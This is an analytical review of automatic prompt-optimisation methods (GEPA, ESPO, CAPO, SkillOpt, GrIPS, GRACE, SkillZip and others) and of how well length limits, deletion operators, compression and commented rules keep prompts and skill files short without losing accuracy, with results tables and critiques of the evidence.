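Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, put a length limit on GEPA, the optimiser that keeps a pool of prompts, to test whether their own optimiser, ESPO, did better only because its prompts were shorter. They told GEPA's reviser to write compactly and set a maximum length ratio of 1.2, which they say stops prompts from growing beyond 1.2 times the length of the starting prompt.

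Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 500 test questions for each task. The table gives accuracy and prompt length in characters. For PUPA, it replaces accuracy with a score for how closely the response matches the expected one.

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | GEPA with length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet (sentiment) | 609 | 68.60% / 1,279 | 71.00% / 740 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 57 | 89.60% / 1,163 | 89.40% / 663 |
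| GSM8K (school maths) | 110 | 96.80% / 660 | 96.60% / 660 |
| HotpotQA (several passages) | 89 | 44.00% / 2,845 | 39.80% / 751 |
| ScoNe (logical inference) | 381 | 85.00% / 1,948 | 86.80% / 1,171 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 187 | 53.60% / 2,736 | 54.18% / 2,311 |
| PUPA (private data) | 67 | 58.80% / 2,518 | 59.24% / 1,904 |
| Average | 214 | 70.91% / 1,878 | 71.00% / 1,171 |

Prompts were 38 percent shorter on average and average accuracy hardly changed, so most of the missing text may have been useless. The results for Tweet, MMLU and ScoNe support this, because prompts there were at least 40 percent shorter and accuracy rose or, at worst, fell by 0.2 points.

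Liu and colleagues read the result differently, arguing that a limit makes GEPA discard rules indiscriminately because it can't distinguish essential rules from redundant ones. Their evidence is HotpotQA, where the prompt shrank the most, by 74 percent, and the score fell by 4.2 points. ESPO's prompt for the same task had 1,008 characters and scored 44.80 percent, so a fairly short prompt could do as well as GEPA's long one if it contained the right rules. However, ESPO also differs from GEPA in how it finds errors, writes candidates and chooses among them.

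Both readings could be right if most of the text is useless on some tasks but a few important rules are missing on HotpotQA. The drop there could also be chance, since the researchers ran the limited version only once per task. Over repeated runs of ordinary GEPA, the HotpotQA score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the limited version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a gap of 4.2 points isn't conclusive.

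It is also unclear how the researchers applied the ceiling. On all seven tasks, the prompt's reported length is more than 1.2 times that of the weak starting prompt in the paper's main results. The Tweet prompt exceeds this limit by only nine characters, but the PUPA prompt is 28 times as long as its starting prompt. The researchers list longer starting prompts for some of the tasks in their tests on other models. If the limit referred to those, four of the seven prompts would still be too long.

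Because the researchers introduced the compact-writing instruction and the limit together, the instruction may account for much of the result. The experiment is decent evidence that GEPA can produce much shorter prompts with little average loss in performance, but weak evidence about hard ceilings. A better test would apply the instruction and the limit separately, then compare the resulting prompts with full GEPA prompts randomly cut to the same length. If the limited prompts did no better than the randomly cut ones, that would support the claim that the limit removes rules regardless of their usefulness.

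### Optimisers that count length

Other optimisers include length in the search itself. Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use the penalised form:

$$f_\gamma(p) = f(p) - \gamma \times \frac{\text{tokens in } p}{\text{tokens in the longest starting prompt}}$$

Here $f(p)$ is the accuracy of prompt $p$, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily length is penalised. Each prompt consists of an instruction and some worked examples. When CAPO mutates the examples, it is equally likely to add one, remove one or leave the number unchanged, within set limits. This avoids the bias towards additions that a model might show if it made the choice.

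*MOPrompt* (2025) treats accuracy and length as separate goals. It searches for the Pareto front, which is the set of prompts that no other prompt can match on both goals and beat on at least one. The user can choose a prompt from this set after the search. The next table compares prompts from searches with and without a length objective. For *MOPrompt*, the prompt without a length objective is the best one from a different optimiser that uses only accuracy.

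| Task | Accuracy only | Accuracy and length |
|---|---|---|
| CAPO, news topics | 89.27% at 297 tokens | 88.80% at 481 tokens |
| CAPO, school maths | 74.93% at 128 tokens | 73.73% at 110 tokens |
| MOPrompt, sentiment, no examples | 87% at 19 tokens | 85% at 12 tokens |
| MOPrompt, sentiment, with examples | 82% at 20 tokens | 81% at 13 tokens |

CAPO's length penalty didn't reliably shorten the final prompt. On news topics, the final prompts were 184 tokens longer with the penalty than without it, although lengths varied a lot across the three runs. Zehle and colleagues report that the average prompt in the population did get shorter during the search. They picked each final prompt by its score on the development questions, so they may have selected a long one. The accuracy differences are small enough to be due to chance.

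In the third row, *MOPrompt* cut seven tokens and lost two points, or about 0.3 points per token. Its shortest prompt for that task had 10 tokens and scored 79 percent, so going from 12 tokens to 10 lost three points per token. With a penalty of one point per token, the 12-token prompt would score highest. That penalty makes sense only for prompts this short, since a 300-token prompt would lose 300 points.

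*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared a reviser that tries to improve accuracy, a condenser that merges and deletes text, and a system with both. All three kept a varied set of prompts from along the front. The table gives the best score in each set, followed by the length of the shortest prompt that kept at least 95 percent of the starting prompt's score. These two figures can come from different prompts.

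| Task | Reviser only | Condenser only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (harmful content) | 63.0 / 1,013 tokens | 53.0 / 279 tokens | 63.0 / 512 tokens |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 41.0 / 2,130 tokens | 32.0 / 400 tokens | 37.0 / 563 tokens |

Keeping short prompts when they appeared was not enough to make the reviser produce them. On BeaverTails, adding the condenser halved the length of the shortest acceptable prompt without lowering the best score. On GoEmotions, it lowered the best score by four points. But when the combined system kept eight prompts per round instead of four, it scored 42.0 on GoEmotions, and its shortest acceptable prompt was 435 tokens. Each of these results comes from one run, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

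The researchers also tried choosing prompts by a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity. Each set of weights did well on the goal it emphasised and worse on the other, as expected from the three-prompt example. Keeping prompts from along the front ranked best overall, but a third of that ranking depends on how well a method covers the front, which favours a method designed to do so.

Both approaches depend on varied candidates. *MAGE* (2026), another optimiser that treats length as a separate goal, found that three candidates per round were too similar in accuracy for a useful comparison, while five were enough.

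### SkillOpt's limit on the number of edits

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, limit how much an optimiser can change in one round. SkillOpt improves an agent's skill file. A typical round has six steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, 40 by default, with the current file.
2. A second model reads the failures and successes in small groups and proposes edits. An edit can append text, insert it at a given point, replace a passage or delete one.
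3. The model merges the proposals, removing duplicates and giving priority to edits that correct failures.
4. It ranks the merged edits and keeps at most $L_t$ of them, where $L_t$ is the edit budget for round $t$. By default, the budget starts at four and falls to two.
5. The program applies the chosen edits and tests the new file on a separate set of tasks.
6. It accepts the new file only if the score is strictly higher. Otherwise, it saves the rejected edits so that the model can avoid them later in the same pass through the training tasks.

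The budget keeps each version close to the last. Yang and colleagues argue that unlimited rewriting can erase useful rules, and that small steps make it easier to learn from what helped and what failed.

It doesn't cap length, because one edit can be as long as the model likes. If edit $i$ adds $a_i$ tokens and removes $r_i$, an accepted round changes the length of the file by

$$|D_{t+1}| - |D_t| = \sum_{i=1}^{L_t} (a_i - r_i)$$

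The budget limits the number of edits but not how much each one can add. Four edits that each add 50 tokens lengthen the file by 200, while a single edit can add 300. In one of the paper's runs, one accepted update took the file from 145 tokens to 883.

An edit budget can make text harder to remove, because deletions count towards it. With a budget of four, deleting ten scattered rules takes at least three rounds, and each round has to raise the score. Deletions also compete with additions for places in the budget. The ranking prompt favours edits that address widespread failures, fill gaps in the file, state general principles and give concrete guidance, and deleting a rule that merely takes up space does none of these.

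The evidence that the budget improves accuracy is weak. SkillOpt scored 87.1 percent on trivia questions with a budget of four and 84.6 percent without a budget. The corresponding scores were 77.5 and 75.7 percent on spreadsheets, and 61.3 and 57.3 percent on advanced mathematics. But in a separate comparison of budgets from 1 to 16, a budget of four scored 56.5 percent on the mathematics benchmark, slightly below the 57.3 percent without a budget. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the size of the budget, and the comparison doesn't include file lengths.

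The final files in the paper's main runs all had fewer than 2,000 tokens, probably because only one to four updates per run passed the test. A longer run with more accepted updates might produce much longer files. Designers who want small edits could avoid this by also limiting the length of the whole file. Exempting deletions from the edit budget would do little as long as the test rejected ties, because a deletion that left the score unchanged would still fail.

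## Operators that delete, test and merge

A length limit forces a reviser to make room but doesn't help it choose what to cut. Other optimisers propose cuts and test them as they do other edits. How well this works depends on what other edits the optimiser can propose and whether it accepts a cut that leaves the score unchanged.

### GrIPS

Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *GRIPS*, introduced a set of edits that several later systems borrowed. Their program, GrIPS, starts from an instruction written for people and splits it into phrases with a grammar parser. Each round produces five candidates, and each candidate differs from the current instruction by one random edit:

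- Delete a phrase wherever it occurs, and store it.
- Swap two phrases.
- Replace a phrase with a paraphrase.
- Add a stored phrase back at a random point.

The program scores the candidates on 100 examples and adopts the best one only if it beats the current instruction. It stops after ten rounds, or sooner if the score stops improving.

The add step in GrIPS can only restore phrases that an earlier round deleted, so the search can't accumulate new rules. Prasad and colleagues count this as a limitation, because GrIPS can't supply information that the original instruction lacked. The text can still get longer, since a swap affects every occurrence of each phrase. If a two-word phrase occurs three times and a six-word phrase occurs once, swapping them adds eight words. But 68.5 percent of the final instructions were shorter than the originals.

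The available edits explain this better than the test does, because the test, like SkillOpt's, rejects cuts that leave the score unchanged. The program is as likely to pick deletion as any other edit, and it has nothing to add until it has deleted something.

On eight tasks with two possible answers each, GrIPS raised average accuracy by 9.4 points for GPT-2 XL, 4.3 for babbage and 2.4 for curie. The last two are early models from OpenAI's InstructGPT family. But always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.8 percent, and only curie clearly beat that after the search, with 66.1 percent. GPT-2 XL reached 58.9 percent and babbage 60.1.

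Prasad and colleagues also switched off one edit at a time, using GPT-2 XL. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points without deletion, and by 1.0 to 1.3 points without each of the other edits. But switching off deletion also disables the add step, which then has no stored phrases to restore. Removing the add step alone lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so deletion itself may have contributed no more than the other edits. With 800 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the ranking of the edits is also uncertain.

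### Why nonsense sometimes worked

Some of the final instructions made little sense. One original instruction was to sort tweets into positive and negative. After the search, the version for curie read "in this task, you are given a text from tweets . In this task." Accuracy rose even though this version didn't mention the sorting or the labels.

The scoring method helps explain this. The program compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" and took the higher one, so the model never had to write a label. The program supplied the choice of labels even when the instruction didn't.

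GPT-2 XL also made little use of what the instructions meant. Before any search, it scored 48.4 percent with full task descriptions and 51.9 percent with a generic instruction that listed only the possible answers, so cutting the descriptions could hardly hurt it. Babbage and curie scored 3 to 3.5 points higher with the full descriptions, so cutting them could lower their scores more. The nonsense instructions show how much wording these early models could do without, but they are weak evidence that a model which follows instructions closely could do without the same words.

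### Evolving a list of edits

In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025) combined edits like these with genetic programming. Their method divides each prompt into six sections, including the task, the output format and the worked examples. It then evolves a short program of edits for each section, such as one that removes the second sentence and then summarises the third. A formal grammar ensures that every program runs.

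The edits include removing, restoring, duplicating, paraphrasing and summarising text. As in GrIPS, none of them is meant to introduce new information. The method scores each edited prompt on a sample of training questions, checks the best of each generation on validation questions, and keeps the one with the highest validation score, regardless of length. A final local search changes which words or sentences the edits apply to.

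The researchers tested three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks. The evolved prompts beat the handwritten ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in 11 after the local search, though one of those wins was by 0.1 points. The main results give accuracy but not prompt length, so they don't show how much text the method saved.

The search could have dropped four of the six sections entirely, but it did not do so in any of the 12 final prompts, despite making an average of 35 edits. Hazman and colleagues suggest that the search leaves a section alone when its text is already good. Another explanation, from the removal-bias theory in genetic programming, is that a cut as large as a whole section will usually remove something the prompt needs.

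An optimiser that can't add information also avoids some bad additions. PromptWizard, a rival method that writes new text, inserted a training question about cheese sales into a prompt for answering questions about tables. Llama 3.2 3B then tried to answer that question whatever it was asked, and its score fell from 24.9 to 2.9. OPRO, another rival, changed the two permitted labels in a hate-speech prompt to "Positive" and "Negative". Because Gemma 2 9B had to write out its answer, it gave invalid labels and scored zero. Both methods work better with larger models. With a 32-billion-parameter model, OPRO improved on the handwritten prompt in three of the four tasks.

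### Reducing a redundant pair to one rule

Suppose a prompt for maths problems contains the rules "Check each intermediate sum" and "Verify every sum before you continue". Either rule is enough, but the model makes more mistakes without both:

| Rules in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| "Check" only | 90% |
| "Verify" only | 90% |
| Neither | 80% |

As with the overlapping rules in the earlier summary prompt, removing either rule alone does not lower accuracy, but removing both lowers it to 80 percent. Deleting the rules one at a time and testing after each deletion leaves one rule in place, with no loss of accuracy.

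The method only works if the editor accepts deletions that leave the score unchanged. A program that requires a higher score would reject the first deletion and keep both rules. GrIPS has this problem, and identical wording doesn't help, because its delete edit removes every copy of a phrase. Deleting both rules would lower accuracy to 80 percent, so GrIPS would reject the edit and keep both.

Merging replaces both rules with one in a single edit, so the program never has to test a prompt that lacks both. But the merged prompt also scores 90 percent, so a program that rejects ties would reject the merge too.

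### GRACE compresses when progress stops

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, avoided this problem by exempting compression from the test. In an ordinary round of their optimiser, GRACE, a model revises the prompt after reading three failures and three successes, and the program keeps the revision only if it scores higher on validation questions. After five rejections in a row, GRACE has a model compress the current prompt by merging or removing redundant parts and turning narrow rules into general ones. The compressed version replaces the current prompt whatever its score. A bad compression does limited harm because GRACE ultimately selects the prompt with the best validation score from the whole run.

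The paper describes one run on CB, a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. By the third step, the prompt listed implications to consider, from conditional clauses, presuppositions and references, and it scored 94.6 percent. The next revisions were more detailed but scored 92.9 and 91.1 percent. At the ninth step, GRACE compressed the prompt by removing the list of implications, and the score returned to 94.6 percent. Four steps later, the prompt had a new list covering beliefs, hypothetical scenarios and conditional statements, and it scored 96.4 percent.

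The list that GRACE removed had not raised the measured score. But the prompt then grew again, much as Chakrabarti's instruction files did after a rewrite. The scores move in steps of about 1.8 points, as they would if each question were one of 56, so the final improvement was probably one more correct answer.

The table compares GRACE with the best of four other optimisers in each group of tasks. DeepSeek-V3 answered the questions.

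| Tasks | GRACE | Best other optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning tasks | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Three biomedical tasks | 82.0% | 77.6% |
| Three general language tasks | 96.6% | 93.9% |

These averages reflect the whole method. To isolate the effect of compression, Shi and colleagues removed it on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type. Without it, the score improved early and then fluctuated with little further progress. They plot prompt length for this task but don't list it, so the exact reduction is unclear. At several compressions the prompt got shorter while the score held steady or rose, but many of the best scores came when the prompt was at its longest, so some of the added text was evidently useful.

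Compression may help a stalled search simply because it makes a large change to the prompt, with the shorter length mattering little. Rewriting the prompt at the same length after five rejections would show whether GRACE works better because of the shortening or whether any large change is enough.

### SkillZip merges repeated rules without running any tasks

SkillZip, the method that Bai and colleagues developed for agents' skill files, doesn't measure performance while it compresses. It works in five steps:

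1. A program divides the file into blocks, using its headings and lists.
2. A model lists the requirements in each block, such as when to use the skill, the order of steps, the required tool settings and the output format. Unclear passages stay word for word.
3. The program looks for repeated rules and repeated sequences of steps. It does not merge rules that apply under different conditions.
4. It chooses the shortest version it can find that still covers every listed requirement.
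5. It writes the new file. As an optional check, a model lists the new file's requirements, and the program restores any that are missing.

This resembles the method that worked best for finding omissions in medical notes, where a model listed the facts before checking for each one.

SkillZip gives a repeated sequence its own definition only if this saves text. For a sequence that occurs $r$ times, with $L$ for length in tokens, the condition is

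$$L(\text{definition}) + r\,L(\text{reference}) < r\,L(\text{sequence})$$

In one of the paper's examples, the separate copies take 94 tokens. The shared version takes 52 (32 for the definition, 17 for the references and 3 for an exception), which saves 42.

Bai and colleagues tested SkillZip with three models on three benchmarks, after the agents' skill files had grown through several rounds of self-improvement. They compared it with SkillReducer, which checks its cuts by running 40 to 80 tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1.

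| Skill file | Average length reduction | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | – | 0.570 |
| SkillReducer | 9.2% | 0.544 |
| SkillZip | 31.2% | 0.577 |

SkillZip's compressed file scored higher than the uncompressed one in five of the nine combinations and lower in four. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.5 points out of 100 to a gain of 4.3, so the compression seems to have done little harm on average. SkillZip took less than five minutes on average, against nearly 17 for SkillReducer. The comparison somewhat favours SkillZip, because SkillReducer suits files with a lot of background material and these files had mostly accumulated repeated rules.

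In the paper's example, SkillZip compressed a maths skill from 936 to 638 tokens. Two of the original rules appeared twice in identical words, and SkillZip kept one copy of each. This removed about 75 words, perhaps a third of the saving. Much of the rest came from merging similar rules and dropping small words.

Dropping words changed the meaning of at least one rule. The original rule was to discard invalid candidates and not list them in the final answer box. The compressed rule ends with "do not list final" and the code for the box, which literally forbids the answer box itself. Another rule still requires the box, and the paper reports almost no loss of performance. But the guarantee that every requirement survives depends on a model reading the text correctly, and a check for each requirement can miss a change in meaning.

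SkillZip also can't remove a useless rule that appears only once, because it keeps every requirement on the list in case a rare one is important.

SkillZip can also run continually, merging each new piece of text as the agent adds it. Over 16 rounds of self-improvement on a maths benchmark, uncompressed skills grew to between 2.5 and 3.7 times their starting length, depending on the model. With SkillZip running from the first round, they grew to between 1.6 and 1.9 times, and accuracy was the same or slightly higher. Starting late was less effective. With one model, Kimi K2.6, the skill ended at 2.6 times its starting length when compression began in round eight, compared with 1.9 times when it began in round one.

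### ESPO looks at all the errors before it writes a rule

ESPO, by Liu and colleagues, combines deletion and merging with other changes to the search. It first runs the starting prompt on 70 training examples and collects every error. A model then groups the errors into three to seven patterns and gives a likely cause and a suggested fix for each.

In one example, the prompt had misclassified 16 tweets. Four of them were factual reports about sport that looked positive because of words such as "wins". A single rule that factual reports are neutral could correct all four. Liu and colleagues argue that GEPA writes several overlapping rules for the same cause because it reflects on only a few errors at a time. For a set of 20 errors in five patterns, with two errors in the rarest, they estimate that GEPA needs about 15 rounds of three errors each to have a 95 percent chance of seeing every pattern.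 Their formula gives an upper bound, and ten rounds are enough if the other four patterns are about equally common.

ESPO next writes new prompts using four strategies:

- Diagnostic revision changes the prompt to address the cause of each pattern.
- Consolidation merges rules and tightens wording without making the prompt longer.
- Ablation softens or removes rules that the model applies too often.
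- Factual injection adds knowledge drawn from the errors.

These strategies usually produce four to six candidates. Over two more rounds, ESPO combines the best candidates, revises them to fix remaining errors, and keeps at most ten.

To choose among the candidates, the program scores each one on 30 validation examples. It then draws 20 sets of 30 from those examples with replacement, so a set can repeat some examples and omit others. The candidate that comes first in the most sets wins, and ties go to the shorter prompt. A cut that leaves the scores unchanged can therefore succeed, which it couldn't in GrIPS.

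Resampling shows whether a candidate's lead depends on a few lucky examples, but it can't help if the 30 examples are unrepresentative. With only 30 examples, no amount of resampling can bring the selection error close to zero, although the paper's theoretical bound suggests it can, because the bound's term for that error shrinks towards zero as the number of resamples grows.

### ESPO's results

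On the seven tasks from the length-limit experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same weak starting prompts, ESPO averaged 74.67 percent and GEPA 70.91 percent. ESPO's prompts averaged 1,004 characters, 47 percent shorter than GEPA's average of 1,878.

| Task | ESPO's lead in accuracy | How much shorter its prompt was |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 8.80 points | 29% |
| Tweet | 6.18 points | 39% |
| MMLU | 4.92 points | 34% |
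| ScoNe | 4.40 points | 42% |
| PUPA | 1.20 points | 70% |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 points | 65% |
| GSM8K | 0 points | 0% |

On PUPA and HotpotQA, ESPO matched GEPA with about a third of the text, so GEPA's prompts for those tasks were much longer than necessary. But the biggest gains in accuracy came on tasks where ESPO saved less text, which suggests that shortening the prompts didn't cause the gains.

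With better starting prompts, ESPO still led by an average of 4.79 points. It also had the best average with each of four other models, using prompts about half as long as GEPA's. Its largest lead, 9.6 points with Qwen3 32B, came mostly from GSM8K, where its accuracy was 91.4 percent and GEPA's was 35.4 percent. Liu and colleagues credit the diagnosis, which found that the model was giving answers in the wrong format, a problem that required a better instruction rather than a deletion.

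### Which parts of ESPO matter

Liu and colleagues added ESPO's three main parts to GEPA separately, first on Tweet alone and then on all seven tasks.

| Added to GEPA | Tweet accuracy | Seven-task accuracy | Seven-task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.60% | 70.91% | 1,878 characters |
| Four proposal strategies | 67.40% | 72.39% | 1,924 characters |
| Selection by resampling | 72.20% | 72.50% | 1,816 characters |
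| Diagnosis of all errors | 70.60% | 73.24% | 1,843 characters |
| All three | 74.78% | 74.67% | 1,004 characters |

On Tweet, the four strategies alone lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their theory that more varied proposals do harm without better selection. The drop is too small to show that, since each score has a margin of error of about 3.8 points. Three of the combinations they tested on Tweet also appear in a separate set of results, with scores that differ from the first set by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Over seven tasks, the four strategies alone raised accuracy by about 1.5 points.

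The prompt lengths are more informative. Used alone, the four strategies made prompts slightly longer, even though they include both of ESPO's methods for cutting. The other two parts shortened prompts by less than 4 percent each, while all three together nearly halved the length. The paper's explanation is that varied proposals add redundant rules unless a full diagnosis guides them. This is plausible, but the seven-task test doesn't include pairs of parts, so it can't show whether two would have been enough.

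Several details suggest that deletion was not the main cause. ESPO applied its four strategies to the starting prompts, which averaged only 214 characters and so contained little to delete. On Tweet, the ablation strategy asked for rules to be softened or removed, but its candidate had 1,214 characters, twice as many as the starting prompt. When ESPO used only one strategy but kept full diagnosis and resampling, its Tweet prompt had 806 characters, almost as short as the 774 it had with all four.

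No strategy did best on every task. Among the first candidates, diagnostic revision did best on Tweet, consolidation on HotpotQA, and factual injection on HoVer and PUPA. Ablation never won outright. The wins on Tweet, HotpotQA and HoVer were each by only one validation example, or 3.3 points. ESPO's lead over GEPA was largest on HoVer, where the best strategy was factual injection, the one that adds text. The component test never removes just consolidation and ablation, so it doesn't measure how much either contributed.

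## Critics asked to cut, and notes that record why text was added

GRACE and ESPO can risk a bad cut because they score the result. People who revise an essay or an instruction file usually have no score, so the obvious remedy is to ask the critic for cuts. A mild request may do little, since SAGE's reviser was told to avoid bloat and still produced a 12,000-token prompt on one task. A stricter prompt could allow only deletions or require a cut for every addition.

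Chain of Density comes closest to requiring a cut for every addition, because GPT-4 had to make room for each new fact. But neither it nor the papers on the optimisers described earlier compare the same loop with and without this requirement, so its effect on a critic is uncertain. The evidence on deletion-only editing is better, especially for code.

### Asking for deletions in code

A program can check whether a model deleted the right lines of code. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 200 real edits in which developers only removed lines. Each task gave a model the whole file and a short deletion request that required cuts in at least three separate places. To succeed, the model had to remove all of the target code and leave everything else working. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result of twelve models, succeeding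 in 79 percent of tasks, while Qwen3-30B succeeded in 18 percent. In about 70 percent of the failures, the model left some of the target code in place.

The researchers then gave five of the models more help. Stressing the instruction to delete and banning workarounds changed success by between −2.5 and +2.5 points. Pointing to the right region of the file added at most 7 points. Only pointing to the exact lines helped every model, raising success by 6.5 to 31.5 points. The plain request had already asked for a deletion, so the first result shows only that emphasis adds little. The results also suggest that a critic should quote the passage it wants removed instead of telling the reviser to tighten the text, though the researchers didn't test this on prose.

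Models delete less when the request doesn't mention deletion. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined bug fixes by five models from 2025, on tasks that all five solved. On average, the models' fixes kept 28 to 35 percent of the lines that the developers' fixes removed. In 29 percent of all passing fixes, the model kept the old code and put a condition or bypass around it, much as a prompt reviser adds an exception to a bad rule. Some of those fixes may be sound alternatives, but they leave more code for the next person to read.

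### Shortening an answer without trimming it

In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) told three small open models to "Be concise". The models' answers shrank by 36 to 50 percent, but the models had written different answers with less content rather than removing repetition from the same ones. When the researchers asked a model which of its own sentences were redundant, it scored 0.495, where guessing would score 0.5. A critic that weak will cut something if told to, but it won't reliably choose the redundant sentences. Larger models may do better.

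The researchers then built a filter that hides a sentence when a second model classifies it as implied by the text already shown. The results scored well on automatic measures of lost content. But the researchers read 936 of the deletions in context and found that 59 percent had removed something needed or damaged the form. In a list of names, for example, the filter could hide "It is a unisex name" because the same sentence had appeared under another name.

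Raising the filter's confidence threshold didn't help, because its confidence was highest for identical sentences. A revised version compared text in a list item only with other text in that item and had several other safeguards. In two new tests, about 10 percent of its deletions did harm, but in the larger test it removed only about 1 percent of the text. In one set of answers, a duplicate detector marked just 2 to 5 percent of sentences as restatements, so there was little repetition to find. If these answers were too long, most of the excess was material that some readers could do without, which a model can't find by looking for repetition.

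Alyosify and colleagues also propose testing any method that shortens text by comparing its output with the original cut off at the same length. They tried 23 kinds of method that need no training, including requests for concise answers. None was better than truncation at selecting what to keep, unless the researchers supplied information about which content mattered.

### Deleting only the caveats

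*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a deletion-only critic for prose. In the study, four models revised paragraphs from computer science papers to meet a reviewer's likely concerns, and they added caveats. A coding model flagged sentences whose caveats had no basis in the original paragraph. Grok 4.7 then deleted only the qualifying part of each flagged sentence and added nothing.

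Two AI reviewers compared 144 revised paragraphs with their trimmed versions. On a ten-point scale, trimming lowered the overall score by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12, so a loop with a judge like these reviewers would tend to reject the cuts. Yet most of the caveats removed seem to have been redundant. Two PhD students checked 60 of them against the full papers and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

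Some of the lower scores may reflect lost content, because they fell further when Grok removed more words. People might also have disagreed with the AI reviewers. Four human readers rated GPT-6 Astra's caveated paragraphs harder to read than versions it had only polished (5.05 vs. 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading), but they didn't read the trimmed versions.

The same study provides the missing evidence on how prose changes over multiple rounds with a critic. In each of three rounds, a model reviewed a paragraph as a peer reviewer would, then revised it to answer the review. The paragraphs grew to two to three times their original length, and the number of unsupported caveats in each rose from the first round to the third. When the model was prompted only to polish the text, the rate of unsupported caveats stayed near that of the originals in all three rounds.

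The revision prompt banned new results, numbers, analyses and citations. Such a ban evidently doesn't stop text from growing when a critic keeps asking for caveats, because caveats don't require new findings. The abstracts that Wu and colleagues studied did settle under a ban on new information, but they had no critic raising objections.

### Training on editors' cuts

Models can cut without special training. In *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written text edited by experts and by models, the models tended to shorten the responses. Cutting well is harder, and researchers have tried to teach it with examples of professional editing.

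*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) describes a collection of 8,035 edits that 18 trained writers made to 1,057 paragraphs written by three models. The writers labelled each edit by the fault it corrected. One label covers unnecessary exposition, which all eight writers in a preliminary study had complained about. Another covers missing detail, and correcting this fault usually makes a paragraph longer. A model trained on the whole collection therefore learns to add as well as cut.

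Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained one model on such edits to find and rewrite weak passages, and another to choose the best of several edited versions. Nine experienced writers agreed with the second model's preferences 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 72.2 percent when the model's scores differed by more than one point. These figures cover overall quality and don't separate cutting from other improvements.

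For code, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7 percent of its training text at that stage. The share of benchmark tasks where the model failed to make required cuts fell from 80.4 to 66.5 percent. About half of that drop came from more correct edits, which rose from 6.5 to 13.7 percent of tasks. The other half came from edits that removed the target but also damaged or changed something else.

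### Attaching a reason to each rule

An editor who knows why a passage is there has a better chance of cutting safely. Chakrabarti tested this by having a model maintain a prompt, with or without comments explaining each rule. The experiment turned IFEval requests into puzzles. It hid the stated requirements, kept the programs that check them, and replaced the request with a vague objective. Each round had four steps:

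1. One model, the executor, did a task under the current prompt.
2. The programs checked its response against two of the hidden requirements.
3. A failure produced a vague complaint, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences. A pass produced no explanation.
4. A second model, the maintainer, added or deleted rules. It couldn't reword them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the maintainer and the executor. The maintainer had no memory of earlier rounds. In the version with comments, it attached a one-line note to every rule it added, recording the suspected requirement, the evidence for it, what would disprove it, the failure that had prompted the rule, and any guesses already ruled out. The next maintainer read these notes, but a program removed them before the executor saw the prompt.

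The table gives the results after 51 rounds on 184 puzzles. All three versions started with 22 to 24 percent of requirements met.

| Comments the maintainer read | Rules at the end | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Notes on this prompt's rules | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The difference in size is a large percentage but amounts to about four rules. The long and short prompts met the same share of requirements, so the extra rules did no visible harm. However, prompts this small are a weak test of whether bloat is harmful.

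Neither version captured the requirements well. The original IFEval instructions met 85.6 percent of them, nearly twice as many as either version. A prompt can have the right number of rules even when some of the rules are wrong. One note Chakrabarti prints records that a response contained the letter "e" eight times and failed the check, yet the attached rule demands exactly eight, so the note preserves a bad inference for the next maintainer.

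Prompt sizes also varied widely around the average. In a shorter run of 15 rounds, 38.5 percent of the commented prompts ended at the reference size, 35.9 percent were smaller but not empty, 15.1 percent were larger and 10.4 percent had no rules. An average excess near zero can therefore come from a mix of prompts with too few rules and prompts with too many.

### What the comments contribute

The maintainer had no memory, so it needed the comments for the file's history as well as for reasons. Without them, it would have had no record that an earlier maintainer had already tried five sections and failed. Human maintainers can usually check a file's history, so comments may help them less.

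Chakrabarti tried to isolate the effect with further controls, using 64 puzzles, 15 rounds and three repetitions. Excess size here is measured against the verified prompt, which leaves out the reference instructions that proved unnecessary.

| Comments | Excess size |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Written but never read | 35.9% |
| Read, but from unrelated puzzles | −0.2% |
| Written and read | 12.7% |

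Writing comments that nobody read produced almost half the reduction. Having to justify each edit may have discouraged weak additions. The margins of error are around 20 points, so that share is a rough estimate.

Unrelated comments shrank the prompts more than relevant ones did, but the share of requirements met was 5.1 points lower. Perhaps the maintainer deleted rules it needed because the reasons in the comments didn't match them. So a smaller prompt doesn't prove that the comments were informative.

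The format of the notes also mattered. In a single run, the excess was 83.6 percent with free-form notes, 84.1 percent with no comments, and −6.0 percent with structured notes. An automated search chose the structured format after several others had done worse, so its measured advantage may be partly luck. One rejected format, a running summary with a digest of the last five rounds, kept the average near the reference size, but 17.9 percent of its prompts ended up empty.

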